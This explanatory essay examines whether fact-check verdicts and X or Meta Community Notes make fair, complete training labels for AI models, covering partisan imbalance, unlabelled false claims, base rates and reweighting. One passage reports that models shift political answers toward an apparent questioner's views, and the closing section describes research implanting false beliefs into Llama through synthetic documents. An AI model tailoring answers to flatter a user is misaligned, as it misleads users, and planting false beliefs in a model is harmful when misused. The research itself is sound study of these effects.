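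A developer can reduce the problem by including the verdict's date in the training example, so that the model learns "unproven as of 9 April 2021". Fact-checkers can update an article after publication, as Lee and colleagues note, so the developer also needs to record when the crawler copied it and to collect the verdicts again before each new round of training.

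## Whether the labels lean politically, and whether models inherit the lean

In the United States, fact-checkers and Community Notes contributors have both flagged Republicans more often than Democrats. Training data built from either kind of label will therefore contain more claims by Republicans than by Democrats marked as misleading. Whether that makes a model trained on the data unfair depends on why Republicans are flagged more often.

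### Three explanations

Republicans could receive more "false" ratings for three reasons. They may share more false claims. Checkers may choose to check Republicans' claims more often, or choose the ones that look wrong. Checkers may also judge the same claim more harshly when a Republican makes it. All three could be true at once, but they affect a model differently.

| Explanation | Are the labels right? | What a model could learn | Data that would reveal it |
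|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference | Yes | That one party is wrong more often, which is true | A random sample of both parties' claims, all checked to one standard |
| Selection | Yes | An exaggerated difference, and too little about the other party's errors | The same random sample, compared with the claims checkers chose |
| Harsher judgement | No | A double standard | Ratings of identical claims with the party's name swapped or hidden |

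Selection misleads a model most when fact-checkers use different criteria to choose each party's claims. Suppose each party makes 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. If fact-checkers pick 300 of Party A's claims and 100 of Party B's at random, the archive will contain about 60 false claims from A and 20 from B. Both shares are still about 20%, so a model that sees the speaker's party learns no difference in accuracy. If fact-checkers instead pick A's 300 claims because they look wrong, 150 of them might be false. Party A would then appear to be wrong half the time, even though every label is correct.

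Even a real difference in how often the parties make false claims can mislead a model. If 30% of one party's claims are false and 15% of the other's, a speaker's party is only weak evidence about any particular claim. A model that relies on party will reject true statements from the first party more often.

### Whose posts get notes

The most direct evidence on community notes comes from *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025). The researchers collected 218,382 notes, written between January 2023 and June 2024, that flagged English-language posts as misleading. They inferred each poster's party from the accounts the person followed and used a language model to settle unclear cases.

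| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Proposed notes that X displayed | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Share of all displayed notes | 70% | 30% |

X displayed 2.3 times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats'. The imbalance was largest on health, where Republicans' posts received 82% of displayed notes, and smallest on the economy, at 64%.

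Renault and colleagues found that Democrats posted more than Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 posts, so the number of Republican posts doesn't explain this. The contributors' own politics are a more serious worry. Mohammadi and colleagues report that Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) found strong partisanship in the Birdwatch pilot. Contributors tended to judge political opponents' posts negatively and rate their notes as unhelpful, and party often predicted these judgements better than content did. If most contributors were Democrats, they would propose too many notes on Republicans' posts.

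But if one-sided judgement explained the extra notes, bridging should remove many of them, because they would need approval from the other side. The Republican share should then be lower among displayed notes than among proposed ones. Instead, it rose from 60% of proposed notes to 70% of displayed ones, which is good evidence that one-sided judgement isn't the whole explanation.

This is weaker evidence against bias in which posts get notes, because nobody checked the posts that received none. Contributors might write many poor notes on prominent Democrats and still miss the errors that deserve a note. They proposed 1,011 notes on posts from Joe Biden's account, and X displayed 13. That suggests his opponents wrote many notes that few others found useful, but it doesn't show how many of his false claims went without a good note.

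The balance also depends on who contributes. Early in the programme, contributors wrote most of their notes on posts by users who seemed to lean liberal, according to research that Mohammadi and colleagues review. Training on the first notes could therefore give a developer the opposite imbalance from training on recent ones. Partisan motives don't necessarily make the labels worse, though. The same review describes a study in which strongly political contributors flagged twice as many posts as others, with no notable loss of quality.

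Two other studies are consistent with a real difference between the parties. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* found that Republican politicians increasingly linked to untrustworthy websites. The trend also appeared with a second, independently compiled set of website ratings. By those ratings, untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% of Republicans' links in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, but stayed below 1% of Democrats' links. Such ratings are coarse, though, and the makers of both sets could share a political lean.

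*@Grok Is This True?* studied people who ask chatbots on X to check posts. Users of both parties asked about Republicans' posts more often than Democrats', so the difference isn't due only to Democrats' suspicion. The two chatbots studied, Grok and Perplexity, also rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often. But the chatbots may have learned from fact-checks and notes, so their ratings aren't independent evidence that the labels are fair.

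### Why agreement doesn't guarantee balance

Bridging makes it hard for one side alone to get a note displayed, but false claims from one party may still be more likely to receive a displayed note than false claims from the other.

Suppose each party publishes 100 false posts, and each post gets an accurate note. Opponents approve of every note. Party A's supporters accept 60 of the notes that correct their own side, while Party B's supporters accept only 30. X would display about 60 notes on A's posts and 30 on B's, so Party A would look twice as dishonest because its supporters accept corrections more readily.

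This could explain the results of Renault and colleagues only if Republicans accept corrections of their own side more readily than Democrats do. Twitter's 2022 survey shows no sign of that, since Republicans found displayed notes helpful less often than Democrats did, but it wasn't designed to test this.

One-sided support also leaves notes unresolved, so the most divisive subjects supply fewer labels, whichever party is wrong.

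Outside the United States, it is less clear what "both sides" means. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (2025) points out that X developed and tested Community Notes in a country where one left–right scale describes political disagreement well. In a country also divided over regional independence, for example, a note could win support from left and right even if every rater from the region objected.

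### Which claims fact-checkers choose

Fact-checkers' archives show a similar imbalance. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025), in *Why Us and not Them?*, counted PolitiFact's verdicts from January 2009 to January 2013, when it was the dominant American fact-checker. PolitiFact checked about 2,200 statements by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats, and rated 69% of the Republican statements and 56% of the Democratic ones "half true" or worse.

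That makes roughly 1,500 unfavourable verdicts on Republicans and 670 on Democrats, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1, the same as for displayed notes. The exact match is a coincidence, since the periods and measures differ, but switching from verdicts to notes is unlikely to remove the partisan imbalance.

Andreottola and Louis-Sidois then work out what an impartial fact-checker would publish. In their model, a politician who lacks a true fact can invent one, but is penalized if the fact-checker exposes it. The fact-checker checks one politician at a time and cares only about catching falsehoods. If Republicans' claims were more often false, the fact-checker would check only Republicans, who would then stop inventing facts. The process settles when both parties' claims are equally likely to be false. An impartial fact-checker should therefore find the same share of falsehoods in each party's claims,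 but PolitiFact found different shares.

Two opposite biases could produce PolitiFact's record. The fact-checker might strongly favour Democrats, and enjoy confirming their true claims as well as exposing Republicans' false ones. Or it might mildly favour Republicans and most want to catch Democrats, who become more careful in response. Both explanations assume that politicians adjust to the risk of a fact-check. If they hardly react, or if fact-checkers choose claims for their newsworthiness, an impartial fact-checker could also find that the parties differ in their shares of false claims.

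How often PolitiFact checks a politician seems to depend heavily on fame. *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* examined how often PolitiFact checked each member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. A fifth of the members received 90% of the fact-checks, and most received none. After accounting for prominence and other factors, the paper found no evidence that PolitiFact checked Republicans more often. This is evidence against the simplest charge of biased selection, but only for members of Congress, not for presidents or television commentators. Counting checks also can't show whether PolitiFact picks weaker claims from one party's politicians.

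### The conservative critique and the reply

Conservative critics mostly object to how fact-checkers select statements to check. In 2011 the *Weekly Standard*, a conservative magazine, accused PolitiFact of "a great deal of selection bias", as quoted by Poynter, which owns PolitiFact. The politics blog Smart Politics (2011) quoted PolitiFact's editor, Bill Adair: "We choose to check things we are curious about." Adair added that they would check a statement if they thought it was wrong. Smart Politics accepted that one party could in theory make more false claims, but objected that PolitiFact neither offered evidence that it chose statements on that basis nor claimed that its sample was representative.

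The complaint has changed little since. Graham (2025), in *When ‘Fact-Checkers’ Are Weaponized Partisan Public Relations*, cites PolitiFact's own count of 1,124 fact-checks on Donald Trump and rejects its claim to be nonpartisan in choosing targets. PolitiFact's Ellen Hine had told readers, "Without keeping count, we try to select facts to check from all sides", adding that it more often checks the party in power and people whose claims repeatedly attract attention. Poynter reports that PolitiFact also defends itself by citing its published methods and funding, and its membership of the International Fact-Checking Network.

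PolitiFact's published methods let readers examine each verdict, but they don't make its fact-checks a fair sample of what politicians say. PolitiFact can inform its readers without a fair sample, but a developer needs one, or some correction for its absence, if the model will learn how often each party is wrong.

Critics also allege that fact-checkers judge Republicans more harshly. AllSides' *6 Ways Fact Checkers are Biased* cites a claim that critical race theory had moved into "all our schools in Virginia", which PolitiFact rated false. AllSides considers the claim exaggerated but true in essence, and argues that PolitiFact would have reached a verdict of true if it had checked whether schools taught themes from the theory. The word "all" justifies PolitiFact's verdict. To show a double standard, critics would need a comparable exaggeration by a Democrat that PolitiFact treated more gently.

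In *Can we detect bias in political fact-checking?*, Fernández-Roldán, Elías and colleagues use Spanish fact-checks to propose, as a first step, a statistical model of how verdicts vary by party. A difference between parties could reflect real differences in honesty rather than bias. Hiding the speaker's party from fact-checkers would test for bias more directly, though they would recognise many famous statements.

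Whether or not the critique is right, it has shaped public trust in fact-checkers. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* describes an experiment in which 1,810 Americans saw misleading posts with either an expert's flag or a community note. Trump supporters rated posts that suited their own politics as 4.5 percentage points more misleading with a note than with a flag, and for Biden supporters the difference was 2.4 points. The difference was about 4.5 points for both groups on politically neutral posts, and notes had no clear advantage on posts that suited the other side. These effects are small, and a note also contains an explanation that a simple flag lacks.

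### The first test on models

A lean in the labels matters for AI only if models pick it up. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) was the first to test whether training a reward model for truth gives it a political lean. The test used facts that few people would call partisan, rather than fact-checkers' verdicts on politicians.

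The training data came from FEVER, TruthfulQA, a set of school science questions called SciQ, and about 4,000 simple true and false statements written by language models. Fulay's team searched all four for political content, found very little, and removed what it found. It then trained three open Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, as reward models on each dataset. Each learned to give true statements higher scores than false ones.

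The team next had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset. Larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left.

The lean varied a lot by topic. Fulay and colleagues estimated a general lean and an adjustment for each topic. Each figure below is the sum of the two, and a positive number means right-leaning statements scored higher. The columns use different scales, so only the signs and the order within a column are comparable.

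| Topic | Trained on truth | Trained on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Healthcare | +0.02 | −0.54 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |

Taxation is the only one of these topics on which both groups of models favoured the right. If left-leaning statements are more often true, that might explain part of the models' left lean on climate change, where scientific evidence bears on the dispute. It does little to explain the lean on labour unions, where the truth-trained models leaned furthest left, because the statements on that topic are mostly about values.

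Wording could also be responsible. If false statements in the training data often contain "not", and right-leaning statements do too, a reward model might learn to give lower scores to statements containing the word. Fulay's team tested this with a simple model that sees only sequences of up to three words. On the machine-written facts, it had a similar lean to the larger models, so wording is a likely cause there. On the other three datasets, its results didn't match theirs.

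GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and some pairs aren't well matched. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights as other citizens. The right-leaning statement is that marriage is only for a man and a woman and that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. The second statement is broader and sounds more hostile, so a reward model might score the first higher for reasons unrelated to party.

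Fulay and colleagues say the cause of the lean remains unexplained, and they leave open whether training for truth produces more or less bias than training for something else. Without that comparison, the lean could come from the truth labels or from what Pythia had already learned. The models are small and old by today's standards. A preference for left-leaning opinions also doesn't show that a model will misjudge factual claims. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with PolitiFact verdicts or Community Notes as the labels.

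### Where a model's lean might come from

Later research suggests that pretraining is one source of the lean. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples of several training corpora. In The Pile, the corpus behind Pythia, they found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the corpora correlated at 0.88 with those of the models trained on them. Pythia may therefore have associated left-leaning statements with ordinary, credible text before Fulay's team trained it on any truth labels.

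Reward models keep value biases from the models they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model rated versions of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one rated versions of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. This shows that two developers could use identical fact-check labels and end up with different values in their reward models, though the comparison didn't test party politics.

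*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that models lean left because training them to be helpful, honest and harmless involves moral assumptions that correlate with left-leaning principles. That could apply to the reward models trained on human preferences. It fits those trained on truth labels less well, because the labels covered only whether statements were true.

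Other researchers find that the lean is real but hard to measure. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models on writing tasks and found that all were closer to Democratic than Republican voters on 20 issues. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used a German voting-advice questionnaire and found, like Fulay's team, that larger models leaned further left. But *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) shows that a popular political quiz exaggerates the lean of some models and that measurements are often unstable.

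A model's measured lean also depends on the apparent politics of the person asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left by default but moved right when the question seemed to come from a conservative Republican. The models that leaned furthest left moved most. These tests may therefore partly measure how models adapt their answers to what the questioner seems to want to hear.

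Whether reward models appear to lean left can depend on the test. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven of them with answers to American opinion surveys. The models' preferences were closest to those of Southerners with less formal education, a group not usually considered left-leaning. Two of the seven, UltraRM and a model from the OpenAssistant project, had favoured left-leaning statements in the test by Fulay and colleagues.

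Averaging can also hide a lean. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found that leading reward models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but preferred them for gender and profession, so their overall bias scores were close to zero. A reward model that favoured the right on taxes and the left on energy could likewise appear neutral in a test that averages across issues.

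### Whether biased labels pass into a model

The best evidence that models inherit bias from labels concerns gender stereotypes. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had models recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They altered a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical choice, trained reward models on these labels, and used the reward models to select answers for fine-tuning. With standard reward models, more bias in the labels led to more stereotyped job recommendations. The fine-tuned models also gave more stereotyped film recommendations, although their training had covered only jobs.

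If fact-checkers judged one party more harshly, a model trained on their verdicts about immigration might learn the double standard and apply it to questions about crime. This prediction is based on an experiment on gender and would still need to be tested with party labels.

As a partial remedy, Gaebler and colleagues built a reward model that adds up separate scores for named behaviours, such as overstating certainty or treating people differently because of their sex. It passed on much less of the bias because none of its scores measured which sex a recommendation favoured. A developer could similarly score an answer's evidence, accuracy and expressed uncertainty, but not the speaker's party.

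Fact-checkers' selection of claims could also affect models through a speaker's record. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, gave seven commercial models PolitiFact claims with invented profiles of the people posting them. All seven were more suspicious if the profile mentioned two earlier posts rated false. The six models that gave ratings raised their estimates of the likelihood that the claim was false by 1.3 to 7.0 points out of 100. If fact-checkers examine one party more closely, its members will collect more "false" ratings, and a model that sees those ratings will rate their next claim as more likely to be false, even if it is true.

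### Choosing labels under federal neutrality rules

American developers who sell to the government also have a legal reason to care about these leans. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, directed federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

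The order doesn't specify which fact-checks or notes developers should train on. But its two principles could conflict if a developer took neutrality to mean equal numbers of corrections for each party. If one party makes more false claims, the developer would have to discard accurate verdicts or add weak ones to make the numbers equal.

Comparing error rates is a better test of neutrality than comparing how often a model flags each party. A developer could collect well-established true and false claims from both parties, keep them out of training, and measure how often the model rejects true claims and accepts false ones for each party. The developer could then swap the speakers' parties wherever the claim still makes sense and see whether the answers change. A model could pass both tests and still flag one party twice as often if that party made twice as many false claims.

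## Which false claims never get a label

The partisan counts in notes and fact-check archives cover only claims that somebody labelled. Most false claims never get a label, so a developer also has to decide how to treat posts that nobody corrected. On X, treating them as true would add a large number of false posts to the training data as examples of true claims.

### How much X leaves unlabelled

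In the first four years of Community Notes, up to January 2025, contributors proposed notes on just over a million posts. Mohammadi and colleagues found that only 13.55% of those posts showed one. X displayed 8.3% of all notes, and 87.7% remained unresolved. Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his police mugshot drew the most notes, 90, and X had displayed none of them.

The 13.55% figure may be slightly too low because X removes deleted posts from its public data, and studies reviewed by Mohammadi's team found that people delete posts more often once a note appears. A developer who downloads the data later therefore misses some of the clearest errors. But the share of notes that X displays has broadly declined since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

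De and colleagues suggest that useful notes go undisplayed because they sound one-sided or because the context a reader needs is scattered across several notes. Mohammadi's team raises the possibility that ratings also split between competing notes on the same post, but doesn't test it.

Coverage also varies by language. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (2025) reports that X displayed an average of 10.9% of notes in languages with over 1,000 notes, but 7.3% in languages with 100 to 999. The rate doesn't depend only on the number of notes, since Serbian had the highest, at 24%. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* also found uneven coverage across EU member states around the 2024 European Parliament election.

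### How late the labels arrive

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) measured how long a displayed note takes to appear.

| Delay | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| From writing a note to its display | 6.2 hours | 21.7 hours |
| From a post to its first displayed note | 15.3 hours | 65.7 hours |

The averages are much higher than the medians because some notes take many days. Mohammadi's team puts the average time from writing to display at 26 hours. On health posts, writing a note takes longer than rating it. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) gives a median of 10.4 hours until someone writes a note and another 7.2 hours until the note gets a verdict, if it gets one.

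Hard-to-reach evidence is one cause of the delay. DiResta found that state and local government websites often block automated retrieval, so her note-writing bot has to wait until a reporter or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere.

A developer who collects posts on the day they appear will miss many labels that arrive later. Waiting captures more labels, but some also disappear. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) followed 6,757 posts for 48 hours after they first showed a note, and note status changed again for 20.6% of them. The developer would do better to use each note's full status history than a single snapshot.

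### What fact-checkers leave out

Measuring gaps in fact-checking requires a list of false claims that doesn't come from fact-checkers. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, used 135 rumours that a group of academic organisations had collected from Twitter during the 2022 American midterm elections. They searched Google for fact-checks of each rumour.

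They found fact-checks for 63 of the 135 rumours, or 47%. Organisations often checked the same rumour, so those 63 had 164 fact-checks between them while the other 72 had none. The median first fact-check came four days after the rumour appeared, by which time people had published 79% of the posts about it. For about a third of the checked rumours, the first fact-check took more than a week.

The type of claim mattered more than how widely it spread. Fact-checkers covered all 9 rumours about statistically improbable results, but only 6 of the 32 about people being prevented from voting. Wack, Duskin and Hodel think fact-checkers prefer claims they can easily refute. Anyone can check a vote total against official records, but a voter who says they were turned away may be the only witness.

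Fact-checkers covered 52% of right-leaning rumours and 21% of left-leaning ones, but after accounting for the type of claim and other features, the team found limited evidence that partisanship influenced coverage. This fits the earlier finding that PolitiFact mainly used fame to choose which members of Congress to check.

The 47% is approximate. The team counted a fact-check only if it appeared in the first ten Google results and came from a source that Media Bias/Fact Check rated unbiased and highly credible, so it may have missed some fact-checks. The list also includes unsubstantiated rumours, and some of the 72 without a fact-check may have been true.

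### Coverage in 2026

Before the November 2026 midterms, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that X's notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false election claims. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard found notes on only 13 of the posts it identified as advancing false claims. Those figures imply a sample of about 188 posts.

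The claims came from NewsGuard's own list. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) describes a tracker of 27 false claims with 382 appearances on 12 platforms. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026), posts spreading 23 of the 27 went unflagged. The 13 notes therefore seem to have covered only four claims, which would give a developer four errors to train on. The published accounts don't say how many of the other posts had a proposed note, so we can't tell whether they went unflagged because nobody wrote one or because contributors didn't agree on it.

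Meta's notes cover even fewer of the claims that professionals check. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, an analysis for the publication Indicator, Mantzarlis (2026) looked for notes on posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of the Instagram posts had a note, compared with 20.5% of the posts on X. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York.

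Meta replied that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with notes as its American fact-checking programme did, and that its notes need time to become established. Both figures can be right if volunteers write about different posts. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) collected 6,519 displayed notes from the month before the midterms and used a language model to sort them by subject. About a quarter were about American politics. Many weren't fact-checks and gave opinions or unnecessary context, so a developer can't assume that a displayed note on Meta's platforms marks a false post.

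| Starting list | Share with a displayed note |
|---|---|
| X posts with at least one proposed note, 2021–2025 | 13.55% |
| X posts in NewsGuard's midterm sample, 2026 | 6.9% |
| X posts that AFP fact-checked | 20.5% |
| Instagram posts that AFP fact-checked | 3.0% |

None of these rates is the share of all false posts that get a note. AFP's list probably makes X look better than it should, because a published fact-check gives contributors a source to cite. NewsGuard's list consists of election claims, which are among the most divisive. Meta doesn't publish the notes that fail, so nobody outside the company can calculate its equivalent of the 13.55% figure.

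### The Los Angeles ballot count

Election claims can go unlabelled even when the evidence is clear and many people rate the notes. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative challenger Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) traces the rumour to a delay in the Associated Press's automated results feed. The feed updated one group of candidates, including the incumbent, Karen Bass, sixty seconds before it added the votes for Pratt's group, and somebody took a screenshot in between. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes and Bass 12,850.

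The county had published the results, and the Trump administration's federal prosecutor in Los Angeles reviewed them and said, "The claim is false." DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that had about 25 million views combined. Fifty-one of the notes refuted the rumour, and X displayed none of them. A dashboard that separates notes with too few ratings from notes whose raters disagree listed nearly all of them as "No Consensus". Thirteen came entirely from AI note writers.

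Eight other notes defended the rumour, and X's AI drafting tool produced an early note that confirmed what the screenshot showed but didn't account for the delay. None of these notes reached consensus either. For a developer, this is worse than having no notes, because accurate corrections and mistaken ones can have the same status.

DiResta describes this as a partisan veto over a basic fact-check. She also points out that a note's raters are mostly people who saw the post, so they may not be a diverse group. She chose this case because the system had failed, but it isn't isolated. During the 2024 presidential campaign, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that accurate notes were not shown to the public on 209 of 283 misleading election posts, as Fortune (2024) reported.

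### Effort or disagreement

Partisan disagreement leaves some notes unresolved, but in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam argue that raters also avoid notes that take work to judge. They collected 2,250 vaccine-related posts from January 2024 to June 2025 on which contributors had proposed notes. They asked 382 Americans to rate how believable the claims were and how hard they would be to check. Two people rated each post, without seeing the notes.

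X had displayed notes on 6.9% of the posts. The rate was 9.3% for claims that people judged very easy to check and 5.0% for those they judged very difficult. Claims that were harder to check also tended to be more believable. For claims that were both hard to check and fairly believable, the rate was 4.6%.

If raters avoid hard claims, notes on those claims should get fewer ratings, whereas if raters disagree about them, the notes should get more "not helpful" votes and more complaints of bias. Wack, Warren and Alam found the first pattern. Contributors wrote just as many notes on hard claims, but the best note on the hardest claims got about 25 fewer ratings than the best note on the easiest, when the average was 69. Most of the missing ratings were "helpful" ones. Raters didn't complain more often that a note was biased or incorrect, although they more often said it missed key points.

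Another possible explanation is that harder claims are more often true and so don't need a note. The team had OpenAI models check every post with a web search, and the models rated the harder claims no more likely to be true than the easier ones.

Effort probably explains much of the difference between easy and hard claims, but it can't explain why most notes fail. Even among the easiest claims, more than 90% of posts showed no note. The best notes received an average of 37 "helpful" ratings and 30 "not helpful" ones. That is far more than the ten or so ratings a note needs, and the split looks a lot like disagreement. But a few heavily rated notes may dominate those averages, and the study didn't examine whether the "helpful" ratings came from one political side, which would be the most direct test of partisan deadlock.

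Both explanations imply that the gaps are systematic. False claims are more likely to be labelled if they are easy to refute, if no faction is determined to defend them and if they circulate in widely spoken languages. A developer therefore can't fill the gaps just by collecting more labels of the same kind. Training a model on these labels would prepare it least for believable falsehoods, which are the ones most likely to fool its users.

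### When a missing label counts as "true"

Suppose contributors propose notes on 1,000 posts, 600 of which are misleading. Suppose also that X displays notes on 136 of the posts, in line with the 13.55% rate, and that all 136 deserve them. Both the 600 figure and the assumption that every displayed note is deserved are hypothetical, though reviewers did find displayed notes on vaccines very accurate.

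| | Misleading | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed note | 136 | 0 | 136 |
| No displayed note | 464 | 400 | 864 |

If the developer treats the 864 posts without a note as sound, 464 of those labels (54%) will be wrong. Treating them all as misleading would still make 400 labels wrong.

The result depends on the first assumption. If only 300 of the 1,000 posts were misleading, 19% of the "sound" labels would be wrong. For vaccine posts, the error could exceed 54%. The OpenAI models in the study by Wack, Warren and Alam judged 72.4% of the 2,250 posts false. If those judgments are right, and all 155 posts with a displayed note were false, about 70% of the rest were false.

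The same mistake would spoil a test of the finished model. A perfect model would flag all 600 misleading posts, but the test would count 464 of those flags as false alarms and only the other 23% as correct. A model that flagged only the 136 obvious cases would get a perfect score.

### When most labelled claims are false

A fact-check archive can mislead a model even when every label in it is correct, because false claims are much more common there than in ordinary conversation. A model trained on the archive learns the archive's base rate, which is the share of its claims that are false.

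Suppose that 85% of the claims in an archive are false, compared with 20% of the claims that users ask a chatbot about. Suppose also that in both settings, a cue such as the phrase "what they aren't telling you" triples the odds that a claim is false. The odds are the probability that the claim is false divided by the probability that it is true. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Archive | Users' questions |
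|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are false | 85% | 20% |
| Odds before the cue | 5.67 | 0.25 |
| Odds with the cue | 17 | 0.75 |
| Probability that a claim with the cue is false | 94% | 43% |

A model trained on the archive would assign a 94% probability that a claim with this cue is false. Among users' questions, the correct figure is 43%, so the claim is more likely to be true than false. The model has learned the cue's effect correctly, but it is badly overconfident because it has carried over the archive's base rate. A calibration test on other claims from the same archive would not reveal the problem.

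### Remedies and what they require

The simplest remedy is to treat a missing label as unknown and leave the post out of training. This avoids the 464 false labels but changes the base rate. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) describes a dataset of about 105,000 posts whose notes all have a verdict. Every note was rated helpful on 64% of those posts. In Mohammadi's data, which include unresolved notes, only 13.55% of posts ever showed a note. A model trained on the *COMMUNITYNOTES* dataset would greatly overestimate how often notes succeed.

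Another option is to keep the unlabelled posts and estimate how many are misleading. In the first example, 136 of the 600 misleading posts, or 22.7%, get a displayed note. A developer could train a model to predict the probability that a post will get a displayed note, then divide that probability by 0.227. A post with a 10% chance of a note would have a 44% chance of being misleading.

That calculation requires the developer to know how many posts are misleading. It also assumes that every misleading post has the same chance of getting a note, which the vaccine study contradicts. X displayed notes on 10.5% of the easily checked posts and 4.6% of the posts that were believable and hard to check. Even if both groups were equally likely to be misleading, the calculation would rate posts in the second group as less than half as likely to be misleading as those in the first.

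**Reweighting** addresses the unequal chances of getting a label by counting examples of under-represented types more heavily. Each example's weight is one divided by the chance that a claim of its type gets a label. In the 2022 election data, fact-checkers covered 6 of 32 rumours about voter suppression, so each of the six would count 5.3 times. Rumours about improbable results would each count once, because fact-checkers covered them all.

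To calculate these weights, a developer needs a list of claims collected without regard to labels, as the researchers did for the 135 rumours. The developer also has to measure whatever affects the chance of a label, including how difficult a claim is to check. Difficulty is hard to measure. In the vaccine study, two people rating the same post barely agreed on it. Weights also can't help when a type of claim has no labelled examples, and fact-checkers covered none of the three rumours with no partisan lean. Counting six suppression rumours 5.3 times each adds no new examples, and the model may learn the peculiarities of those six.

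Reweighting can also correct the base rate. If 85% of an archive's claims are false and the developer wants the equivalent of a collection where 20% are, each true claim would have to count about 23 times as much as each false one. This works only if the archive's true claims resemble the true things people say, and often they don't, because fact-checkers chose them for sounding doubtful.

The developer could instead add true claims that someone has checked. These claims need to match the false ones in subject, style and source, and some should contain the same suspicious phrases. If the false claims come from social media and the true ones from an encyclopedia, the model may just learn to distrust informal writing.

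The best source of such claims is a random sample of the posts without labels. Checking 100 of the 864 posts in the first example would give the misleading share to within about 10 percentage points, and would supply verified true claims in the right style. This would take about 50 hours at half an hour per post, the limit Allen and colleagues set for their freelance fact-checkers. The hardest claims would take longer, and some would remain unsettled. But the checkers wouldn't need approval from both political sides, so they could use the county's published results to label the Los Angeles posts false.

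## What a model learns from text marked as false

A developer who trains a model on well-checked claims has to include the false ones in some form, and most ways of correcting a claim repeat it. A model trained on "Police arrested 183 arsonists. False." only learns to predict that text, whereas a person reading it understands that "False" cancels the claim before it.

Suppose a 20-word warning appears above a 480-word false article. About 96% of the words the model learns to predict belong to the article. The model could predict them better by treating the article's claims as true, or by treating them as true only below such a warning. Both work equally well on the training text, and that text doesn't show the model how to answer when a user later asks about the subject without a warning.

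The arson claim is a real one. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. As Tian and Rizoiu (2026) recount in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Training on a fact-check of those posts could have three outcomes:

- The model learns the correction and answers that police charged 24 people.
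- The model absorbs the claim and answers that police arrested 183 arsonists.
- The model becomes more sceptical of everything. It rejects the 183 arrests, but would also reject a true report that police charged 24 people.

### Warnings above false documents

The most detailed evidence on models absorbing false claims comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). The researchers deliberately implanted false facts because control over what a model believes could be useful for AI safety. For each fact, they started from a description of a world where it is true, such as one where bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Language models turned the description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on these documents and an equal number of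 ordinary web pages.

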